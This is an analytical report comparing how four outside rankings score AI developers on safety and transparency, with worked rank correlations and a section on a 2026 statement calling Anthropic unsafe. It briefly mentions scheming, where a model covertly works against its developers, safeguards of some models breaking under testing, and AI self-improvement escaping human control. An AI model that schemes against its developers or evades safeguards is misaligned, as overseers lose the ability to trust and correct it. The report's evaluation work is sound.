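# Agreement and disagreement among external safety rankings of AI developers

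## What the rankings measure and how two of them can differ

Companies that build advanced AI models decide largely for themselves how thoroughly to test a model before release and how much of the testing to publish. Since 2023, several outside bodies have used what the companies disclose to score them on their safety practice or openness and rank them. This report calls such a list a safety ranking, and the body or person that produces it a rater. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, expect regulators, investors, campaigners and firms that build products on the models to use such scores. Many of these readers will see one number or letter per company, and that score depends a good deal on who the rater is.

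The rankings mostly place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the other large developers. They disagree somewhat about Google DeepMind, and much more about Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers.

### Who rates whom

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It grades companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth and latest edition and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. FLI chose them mainly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard in April 2026, but also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

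SaferAI is a risk management nonprofit, based in France according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). It scores twelve companies. Five are also on FLI's list, and the other seven are Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the Korean company Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) built AI Lab Watch alone, out of worry that powerful AI might cause an existential catastrophe. It covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores have not been updated since.

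Academics, chiefly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products run.) For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Several of the 13, such as IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and appear in none of the other three rankings.

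Some rankings score models rather than the companies that develop them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### The Seoul commitments and the missing companies

SaferAI's unusual list goes back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that a group of companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, which is its policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes how these frameworks usually work. The company sets a threshold in advance, the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, and a model that reaches it triggers a specific risk assessment and protective measures.

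Stelling and colleagues name six developers that signed the pledge but had not kept it by publishing a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. SaferAI scores only frameworks, so it leaves out all eight developers.

Cohere, which published a framework, has the lowest score in SaferAI's table, at 8%. Mistral signed the same pledge but published no framework, so it has no score. A reader who looks only at the table could conclude that Cohere is the furthest behind. FLI's reviewers instead grade every company on safety frameworks, whether or not it has one. In July 2026 they gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F in that category, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-.

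The twelve companies that published safety frameworks did not all write the same sort of document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, notes that the NVIDIA and Cohere frameworks emphasise domain-specific risks rather than catastrophic ones. SaferAI applies the same criteria to all twelve frameworks.

### What counts as evidence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses the widest range of material. Its staff collect company reports, research papers, policies, interviews with executives, results on public safety benchmarks and news coverage. For the 2026 edition, they stopped collecting on 3 June. They also sent each company a questionnaire with 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered and the other four did not. Answering helps a company because the answers can fill gaps in the public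 record and because FLI has an indicator for taking part. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

SaferAI rates each company on a single document, its safety framework. The 2024 edition drew on everything a company published, and Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for the change. A framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did only once. Large companies also publish more than small ones and would get credit for volume alone. Relying on the framework means that real work can go uncredited. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking its own models to find unforeseen flaws) in 2022, but SaferAI gives it no credit for the practice because its current framework omits it. A company can also get credit for a commitment that it writes down and then ignores.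 Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good.

AI Lab Watch relied on public information about what companies had done or planned. The Transparency Index team first asks each company for a report answering the index's questions, and in 2025 seven companies wrote one. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the team compiled the information itself, using an AI agent to help search and people to check what it found. Companies that write their own reports and engage with the team score considerably higher, as Wan and colleagues note, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the process.

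### From evidence to a score

FLI's 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, read the evidence and give each company a letter grade per domain, though not every expert grades every domain. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so an expert who thinks testing by outsiders matters far more than bounties for finding flaws can base the grade on the testing. FLI averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

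Because of that last step, existential safety and information sharing each make up a sixth of the final score, even though existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. Existential safety here means preparation for AI systems that could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

The letter grades also hide differences between scores. On FLI's scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7, and the published grades appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28 therefore becomes a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind's 2.01, although OpenAI is 0.02 points short of a C+.

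SaferAI scores each company's framework on 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and each criterion has a fixed weight. One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the maximum risk it is willing to accept in each area. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 25% for partial treatment, with further steps at 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more reviewed it. SaferAI publishes the reasoning for all 780 scores, which makes them easier to challenge than those of the other three rankings. It also discloses a conflict of interest, having helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

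SaferAI's percentages are very low largely by design, because its criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The median company scores 18%. SaferAI also calculates a "peer ceiling" of only 51%, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision found in any rival's framework.

AI Lab Watch weighted its criteria and their categories by how important its author, Stein-Perlman, judged them. It also set a severe standard. For planning, Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four companies 0%. No company got more than 5% for security against the most capable hackers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that launched the scorecard, Stein-Perlman admitted "I don't feel great about the numbers" and recommended the site mostly as a collection of information.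 One reader objected that nobody could say what a score of 37% meant. That complaint is fair, but the order of the companies can be informative even if the percentages have no clear meaning.

The Transparency Index has the simplest scoring, with one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Some indicators overlap with the concerns of the other raters, such as whether the company discloses risk thresholds or names the outsiders who tested the model. Many do not, such as those on how much water the final training run consumed, what the people who produced training data earned, and which businesses use the model most. Because the points are for disclosure, a company that discloses a poor practice will generally score higher than one that does not disclose a good one.

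The raters also borrow from one another. The structure and underlying evidence of FLI's safety frameworks domain come from SaferAI, and FLI's existential safety domain draws on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. FLI's own reviewers assign the grades, but agreement between FLI and SaferAI about a framework is still weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

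### The latest scores

Ten companies appear in at least two of the four rankings. Future of Life Institute (FLI) scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the rest are out of 100. The SaferAI column comes from the March 2026 version of the paper by Stelling and colleagues, and omits a further SaferAI update in July 2026 that FLI mentions. For AI Lab Watch, the table gives the two overall scores that Stelling and colleagues quote, and "rated" for the other companies AI Lab Watch covered. A dash means the rater did not score the company.

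| Company | FLI (July 2026) | SaferAI (March 2026) | AI Lab Watch (September 2025) | Transparency Index (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | rated | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | rated | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 20% | 41 (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% | 31 |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | – | – | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | rated | 14 |
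| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | – | rated | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | – | 18 |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | rated | – |
| Amazon | – | 18% | – | 39 |

The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the totals for DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The totals for six other companies are their May 2024 scores minus the drops that Wan and colleagues report, which are 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 29 for Meta, 37 for Mistral and 14 for OpenAI. Part of each drop may reflect harder questions, since the team rewrote the indicators between the two rounds of scoring.

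The columns date from different times, and a few months can matter in this industry. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and FLI's reviewers looked at the replacement when they graded the company in June 2026.

The rankings also have few developers in common. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in all four. FLI and SaferAI share only those five, FLI and the Transparency Index share eight, and every other pair shares six.

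### Three kinds of disagreement

Two raters may rank a company differently because they know different things, chose to measure different things, or disagree about what matters. In a hypothetical example, two raters, Ruiz and Sato, score two developers, Alder and Birch, out of ten on how well outsiders tested the latest model before release and how much the company has told the public about its training. Alder gets 8 for testing and 2 for openness, and Birch gets 4 and 7.

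Now suppose Sato learns that Alder's outside testers had the model for only two days, and cuts the 8 to a 3. Ruiz has not heard this and keeps the score at 8. This is an evidence disagreement, in which two raters apply the same criterion to one company but see different facts or read the same facts differently. If they discussed the evidence, the gap between their scores would probably shrink.

Suppose instead that they accept all four of the original scores, but Ruiz gives testing three quarters of the weight and Sato gives it one quarter. Ruiz's totals are 6.5 for Alder and 4.75 for Birch, while Sato's are 3.5 and 6.25. The order flips even though they agree on every score. In a criteria disagreement like this, two raters measure different things or weight the same things differently. Leaving a question out is the extreme case, because it gives that question a weight of zero.

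Ruiz and Sato may have chosen different weights because their values differ. Perhaps Ruiz mostly fears a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, while Sato mostly fears a few secretive companies gaining power over everyone else. Raters can disagree about which harms matter most or what standard a company must meet, and these disagreements shape their criteria and grades. A different standard can change the grades even when both raters use the same facts and ask the same question. If Sato thinks AI developers should satisfy the rules for a nuclear plant, Alder's testing might get a 2 and Birch's a 1.

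Raters can choose different criteria without having different values. SaferAI read only frameworks mostly so that it could compare large and small companies fairly, and a rater with quite different fears could have made the same choice. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), however, made a choice that does reflect its values when it gave existential safety its own domain. FLI writes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject, and that it included it because planning for such risks has become a pressing need. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A rater who thought that call misguided would be unlikely to count endorsing it as good conduct.

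Differences in evidence can also be hard to tell apart from differences in criteria. SaferAI's researchers know that companies publish other documents about their safety work, but deliberately exclude them. A gap between rankings counts as a difference in criteria when a rater has seen a fact and ruled it out, and as a difference in evidence when the rater has missed it.

Researchers studying corporate sustainability ratings met this problem earlier and had far more data. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. It split the divergence between them into scope (which attributes an agency includes), measurement (how it assesses a given attribute) and weight (how much the attribute counts). Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight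 for 6%. The paper also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influenced its scores on particular attributes.

Differences in scope and weight are both disagreements about criteria. Differences in measurement are mostly disagreements about evidence, but two agencies may also judge the same attribute by different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for labour practices, and that is a choice of criteria. The decomposition has no separate share for values, since it shows where two scores differ but not why the raters built them that way. The exercise would be hard to repeat exactly on the AI rankings because FLI's reviewers choose their own weights and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of an FLI grade comes from weighting and how much from judgment of the facts.

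### Measuring how closely two orderings match

A letter from FLI and a percentage from SaferAI have no common scale, but the orders in which they put the companies can be compared. The standard tool is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), a number from -1 to 1 that tells how closely two orderings match. Take the companies that both raters cover, rank them from 1 to *n* under each rater, and for each company *i* take the difference *d* between its two ranks. Then

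$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, -1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If two companies tie, each gets the average of the places they share. ρ is then computed as the ordinary correlation coefficient of the ranks, because the short formula is exact only without ties.

If two raters order five companies, and the second rater swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, four companies move by one place each. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 - 24/120, or 0.8. If the second rater instead keeps the first four companies in the same order but moves the last one to the top, the squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which add up to 20. ρ is then 0, which indicates no correlation, even though the raters agree on the order of the other four companies. When two rankings share only five to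 eight companies, disagreement about one company can determine ρ.

Spearman's measure also ignores the distance between scores. In SaferAI's table, Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point and trails OpenAI by twelve, yet each gap counts as a single step when only the five shared companies are ranked. It therefore helps to look for tiers as well, meaning groups of companies whose scores are close together and well apart from the next group's. Wan and colleagues sort their 13 companies into three tiers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78 points; seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, average 36; and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15.

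## How closely the orderings match

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) July 2026 index and the December 2025 Transparency Index share eight companies, more than any other pair of these rankings. They are also useful to compare because FLI grades safety practice while the Transparency Index counts disclosures, so a company could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

### Eight companies, worked in full

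Comparing the two orders requires removing the companies that appear on only one list. FLI's list drops Z.ai, which did not respond when Wan and colleagues contacted it for the Transparency Index. The index drops five companies, including IBM, which ranked first. The remaining eight keep their order on each list and get new ranks from 1 to 8.

| Company | FLI rank | Transparency Index rank | Difference | Squared |
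|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | -1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | -2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times 63} = 1 - \frac{108}{504} \approx 0.79$$

That is a high figure for two rankings designed to measure different things, but it is mostly due to both raters putting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the first three places. If those three are removed, the other five companies each move up three places in both lists, so the differences between their ranks stay the same. The squared differences for these five add up to 16, so ρ is 1 - 96/120, or 0.2. The raters agree on which company is better in six of the ten possible pairs, compared with an average of five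 by chance.

If the raters agreed only that these three companies belong above the other five, and ordered the companies within each group at random, ρ would average 0.71. For two random orderings of *n* companies, the sum of the squared rank differences averages *n*(*n*² - 1)/6, which is 4 for three companies and 20 for five, or 24 in total. The actual ρ of 0.79 is only slightly higher, so the raters agree mostly on which companies belong in each group and much less on the order within the groups.

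DeepSeek contributes half of the 18. Without it, ρ for the lower group rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The two raters may broadly agree about the lower group but disagree sharply about DeepSeek. However, only four companies remain, and swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings of four also gives 0.8, so it would be unwise to rely on this figure.

### How wide the gap is below the top three

The two raters agree on which companies rank highest, but not on how far ahead those companies are. In the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) scores, the widest gap between neighbouring companies is 0.69, between Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). The gap below the third company was 0.53 in July 2025 and 0.91 in December 2025, when FLI called it substantial.

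The Transparency Index has no such gap. OpenAI has 35 points, DeepSeek 32 and Meta 31, and Wan and colleagues place all three in the same tier. Three points is a small difference on this index, where scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after the team showed each company its provisional result and discussed it. If DeepSeek had scored four points higher, it would have overtaken OpenAI, and ρ would be 0.67.

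The two raters' disagreement about the lower five companies does not come just from the index's questions on subjects such as electricity, water, training data and data workers. Wan and colleagues publish each company's results by subject, so it is possible to count only the 17 indicators on risks, on safeguards built into the model and on monitoring after release. OpenAI gets 12 of the 17, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Mistral 4, Meta 3, DeepSeek 2, and Alibaba and xAI none. The same three companies lead, but Google is much closer to Mistral than to Anthropic. The disagreement about the other five gets worse, with ρ at about -0.36, mainly because Mistral is last in FLI's order but fourth in this one.

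### The other five pairs

The four raters form six pairs, which are compared below. Where there is a choice of editions, each comparison uses ones reasonably close in time. The AI Lab Watch scores come from an archived copy dated 13 July 2025, which gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. The last column gives the chance that a random ordering would match at least as well.

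| Pair | Shared companies | Sum of squared differences | ρ | By luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI (July 2025) and AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | 6 | 4 | 0.89 | 2% |
| AI Lab Watch (July 2025) and Transparency Index (December 2025) | 6 | 6 | 0.83 | 3% |
| AI Lab Watch (July 2025) and SaferAI (March 2026) | 6 | 6.5 | 0.81 | 4% |
| FLI (July 2026) and Transparency Index (December 2025) | 8 | 18 | 0.79 | 1% |
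| FLI (December 2025) and SaferAI (March 2026) | 5 | 6 | 0.70 | 12% |
| SaferAI (March 2026) and Transparency Index (December 2025) | 6 | 16 | 0.54 | 15% |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and AI Lab Watch agree most closely. In July 2025, FLI scored Anthropic at 2.64, OpenAI at 2.10, Google DeepMind at 1.76, xAI at 1.23, Meta at 1.06 and DeepSeek at 0.37. AI Lab Watch ranked them in the same order, except that it put Google DeepMind above OpenAI and Meta above xAI. It also has the clearest top tier of any rater, with third-place OpenAI 12 percentage points ahead of fourth-place Meta.

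SaferAI's ordering matches the others least. The two weakest pairs both include it, and its top tier has two members rather than three. In its ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI score at least nine points above every other developer, while Google DeepMind is only four points above xAI. Stelling and colleagues note that their order differs from FLI's and AI Lab Watch's, and attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments in safety frameworks. On that account, the disagreement is about criteria, since the other two raters also consider things such as published safety research.

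The Transparency Index's ordering agrees least with SaferAI's. Among the six companies both rank, SaferAI places OpenAI and Meta two positions higher than the index does, and Google and Amazon two positions lower. Both rank Anthropic first and xAI last.

### What five to eight companies can show

Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders match a given one with a ρ of 0.7 or more. The probability of getting a match that close by chance falls below one in twenty only when ρ is at least 0.9. By that standard, the two weakest correlations in the table might be due to chance, and the other four probably are not.

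Ruling out random grading is a low bar, and the correlations are too fragile to show how much the raters agree. FLI's correlation with SaferAI is 0.7 using FLI's December 2025 edition and 0.9 using the July 2026 edition, though the only change in the order of the five shared companies is that Meta and xAI traded places. In December xAI led Meta by just 0.07 points (1.17 to 1.10), so slightly higher grades for Meta would have produced the 0.9 correlation then. The table is therefore not good evidence that FLI is closer to AI Lab Watch than to SaferAI.

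How closely the rankings match also depends on which companies are compared. SaferAI's list leaves out developers without a framework, several of which are near the bottom of FLI's. Comparing the five companies that remain does not show whether the two raters would agree about Mistral or DeepSeek. The Transparency Index's three best performers do not appear in any of the safety rankings, so none of the correlations here include them.

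Despite these doubts, the rankings roughly agree on the top three companies. Anthropic comes first in every ranking in the table when each is limited to the companies it shares with another rater. OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually take the next two places, but SaferAI puts Google DeepMind behind Meta, and the Transparency Index puts Amazon ahead of OpenAI when Amazon is among the shared companies. The order of the remaining companies varies by rater.

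### Whether the raters are independent witnesses

The four investigators agree on the top three companies, but they did not work separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence that those companies handle safety better. FLI has borrowed from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch since at least July 2025, when its report said that the safety frameworks domain "imports" SaferAI's assessment. In 2026 FLI's staff added newer papers and more companies to AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. FLI also counts two safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that runs the Transparency Index, although those test how models behave, not what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues, too, cite AI Lab Watch for the fact that xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded thresholds in the company's own draft framework.

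FLI replies that it took over the evidence but left all the scoring to its reviewers. Their grades partly support this. In July 2026 the reviewers had SaferAI's indicators but gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, although SaferAI ranked Meta higher. A year earlier, when FLI described the assessment as imported, both companies had a D+. By December 2025 Google DeepMind had risen to a C+, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta stayed at D+.

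FLI publishes a letter grade for each domain, so one can roughly check the effect of the borrowing by dropping the domain with the borrowed material and adding up the other five. Dropping existential safety does not change the July 2025 order of the six companies that AI Lab Watch also covers, and dropping safety frameworks does not change the July 2026 order of the five that SaferAI also covers. In the December 2025 edition, dropping safety frameworks ties Meta with xAI, which brings FLI's order slightly closer to SaferAI's. The test is imprecise because the grades are rounded, but it gives no sign that borrowing created the agreement.

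The raters all rely on what companies write about themselves in model cards (the reports that accompany a new model), policies and frameworks, so they read largely the same documents. If a model card overstated how thoroughly a company had tested a model, FLI, AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index could all give the company too much credit, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

Companies that publish more also have an advantage with every rater. FLI concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will look much like one that does not test. This could explain why a transparency ranking and a safety ranking agree, even if the leading companies are no safer than the others.

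FLI and the Transparency Index both cover system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), rules for the model's behaviour, testing by outsiders before release, rewards for finding flaws, and whistleblower policies. Several of these topics belong to FLI's information sharing domain. Dropping that domain leaves FLI's order of the eight shared companies unchanged, and ρ remains 0.79. But disclosure also affects the other five domains. For example, FLI's reviewers can grade a company's tests for dangerous capabilities only if they can find out about those tests.

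The Transparency Index is the best candidate for an independent check on FLI's grades, because its scoring doesn't depend on them. Wan and colleagues wrote their own indicators and had outside researchers and an advisory board review them. Two team members scored each item separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. The 0.79 correlation between the index and FLI's grades is therefore better evidence of independent agreement than the 0.89 between FLI and AI Lab Watch, which share evidence and a central concern with existential risk.

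Raters could rely less on company documents by testing the models themselves. The research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's held while Google's and xAI's broke, which splits the top three.

### The order in 2023

The current order of developers predates the latest editions of all four rankings. In October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of advanced AI, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, compared these policies with the recommended practices.

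Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice it clearly met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for the rest. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic got 82% of the 84 possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

Anthropic was then the only one of the six with a published policy for strengthening safeguards as its models grew more capable. That policy was the forerunner of today's safety frameworks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points because they were still preparing theirs, as did Microsoft because it only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues connected this with its support for open-weight models.

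Leaving Microsoft aside, the top three in the 2023 review were the same as now, and in the same order that AI Lab Watch gave them in July 2025. The two rankings were not fully independent, because Zach Stein-Perlman, who built AI Lab Watch, was one of the review's nine named authors.

The Transparency Index published its first edition in the same month, and its order correlates negatively with the Leverhulme order. Among the five companies that both covered, the Index ranked Meta first, followed by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. The squared differences in rank add up to 28, which gives a ρ of -0.4. Meta accounts for 16 of the 28 because it was first in the Index and last in the Leverhulme order.

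In December 2025, the index ranked the same five companies in the order Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. This order correlates with the 2023 Leverhulme scores at ρ = 0.9. The safety and transparency rankings thus came to agree fairly recently, because the transparency ranking changed.

The companies' own conduct accounts for some of the change. Stanford CRFM reports that Meta and OpenAI fell from the first two places to the last two among the six companies the index has followed since 2023, and Wan and colleagues found cases where companies had stopped disclosing certain information. But the questions also changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged into the 2025 edition, and 55 were new. The new subjects included whistleblower protection, internal review before release and misuse reporting, which are closer to what the safety raters had already been asking about.

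## Anthropic: first in the rankings, unsafe to its critics

All four raters rank Anthropic first among the companies they all cover, which makes first place the most stable position in these rankings. In November 2026, however, more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Three signatories hold senior posts at the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic first.

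### Where the lead comes from

Anthropic has or shares the highest letter grade in all six domains of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index of July 2026. The last column below shows Anthropic's lead over second-placed OpenAI, converted to points on FLI's scale.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Current harms | B- | C | 0.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | 0.4 |
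| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | 1.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | 0.6 |

The leads add up to 2.7 points, and governance supplies more than a third of that. (Rounding to letters makes the sum a little too large. The true lead is 0.38 points overall, or about 2.3 across the six domains.)

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. FLI's reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies, but did not say this of Anthropic. Even the best policies score at or near zero on matters such as how the company should investigate a complaint.

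On current harms, both companies do well on safety benchmarks. The reviewers counted against OpenAI alleged cases of self-harm and wrongful death, including one in which a family's lawsuit claims the company removed safeguards over time. A product with more consumer users tends to have more such cases, and FLI doesn't mention adjusting for this in its description of the indicator.

The reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed. It creates a Responsible Scaling Officer and provides for outside reviews of the company's compliance and its risk reports. At OpenAI, by contrast, leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. On information sharing, the reviewers credited Anthropic for publishing its system prompts and its specification of how its models should behave.

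OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic in risk assessment, although both received a C+. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's score as 2.54. A C+ starts at 2.3, so Anthropic trails by at most 0.24 points. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks. One praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, but the panel noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

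In SaferAI's ranking, which is much closer, Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic leads on risk governance and risk treatment, and OpenAI leads on risk identification and risk analysis. The four categories have equal weight, so about four more points in any one of them would tie OpenAI with Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgment, and a gap this small is close to a tie.

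Anthropic's advantage in governance comes partly from being the only one of the twelve companies to document a position similar to an executive risk officer. Rivals could probably catch up more easily in governance than in other areas. The peer ceiling for governance is 75%, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still need to be invented.

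The Transparency Index gives Anthropic a clearer lead over OpenAI, by 46 points to 35. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI discloses enough and Anthropic does not: rewards for finding flaws in its AI, and its policy on keeping and deleting data. The two companies must therefore share 33 points, and Anthropic has 13 that OpenAI lacks. Anthropic scored higher even though, unlike OpenAI, it did not write its own report for the index.

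Anthropic scores highest of the frontier companies on this index, but the group's scores are mediocre. Anthropic's 46 is less than half of IBM's 95, and Writer and AI21 Labs also score well above it. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major AI developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

### A ranking that OpenAI leads

At least one other comparison puts OpenAI first. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored 83%, and the average was 53%.

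The commitments cover testing before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, publishing what models can and cannot do, researching societal risks, and using AI on major social problems. None of them requires a safety framework with thresholds, a strategy for existential safety or a whistleblowing policy. Whistleblowing dominates the domain where Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is largest in FLI's index. The reporting of flaws, which the commitments do cover, is one of the two subjects on which OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic.

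The disagreement is mostly about criteria. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their existing promises, and did not try to decide what a safe company would do.

The two approaches also treat missing information differently. Under the first, companies averaged 17% on the commitment to protect model weights, and 11 of the 16 got zero. A company that protects its weights well but does not disclose this loses points. FLI also considers this kind of security critical, but does not grade spending on it because companies rarely disclose that spending. The same company would therefore gain no points from FLI.

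### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Six days later, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories.

The central charge concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories write that Anthropic warns this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents this as a conflict between the company's safety branding and its conduct. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the Center also says Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February 2026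 dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The introduction to the statement says that Anthropic's competitors are racing too. It singles out Anthropic as the only one that presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. The signatories do not claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors.

A careful developer might reply that if it stopped, less careful ones would reach the same capabilities first. The Center for AI Safety objects in an earlier newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, that this reasoning reinforces itself. When a company loosens its commitments to avoid falling behind, development speeds up, and every company then has more reason to loosen its commitments again. If that is right, a careful company's participation does some harm that its own safety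 practices do not remove.

Nate Soares, who signed the statement and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is less sure that taking part is always wrong. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can do it more safely than the competition. But Soares argues that a company that makes this choice takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force that choice, and thinks Anthropic falls short of that duty.

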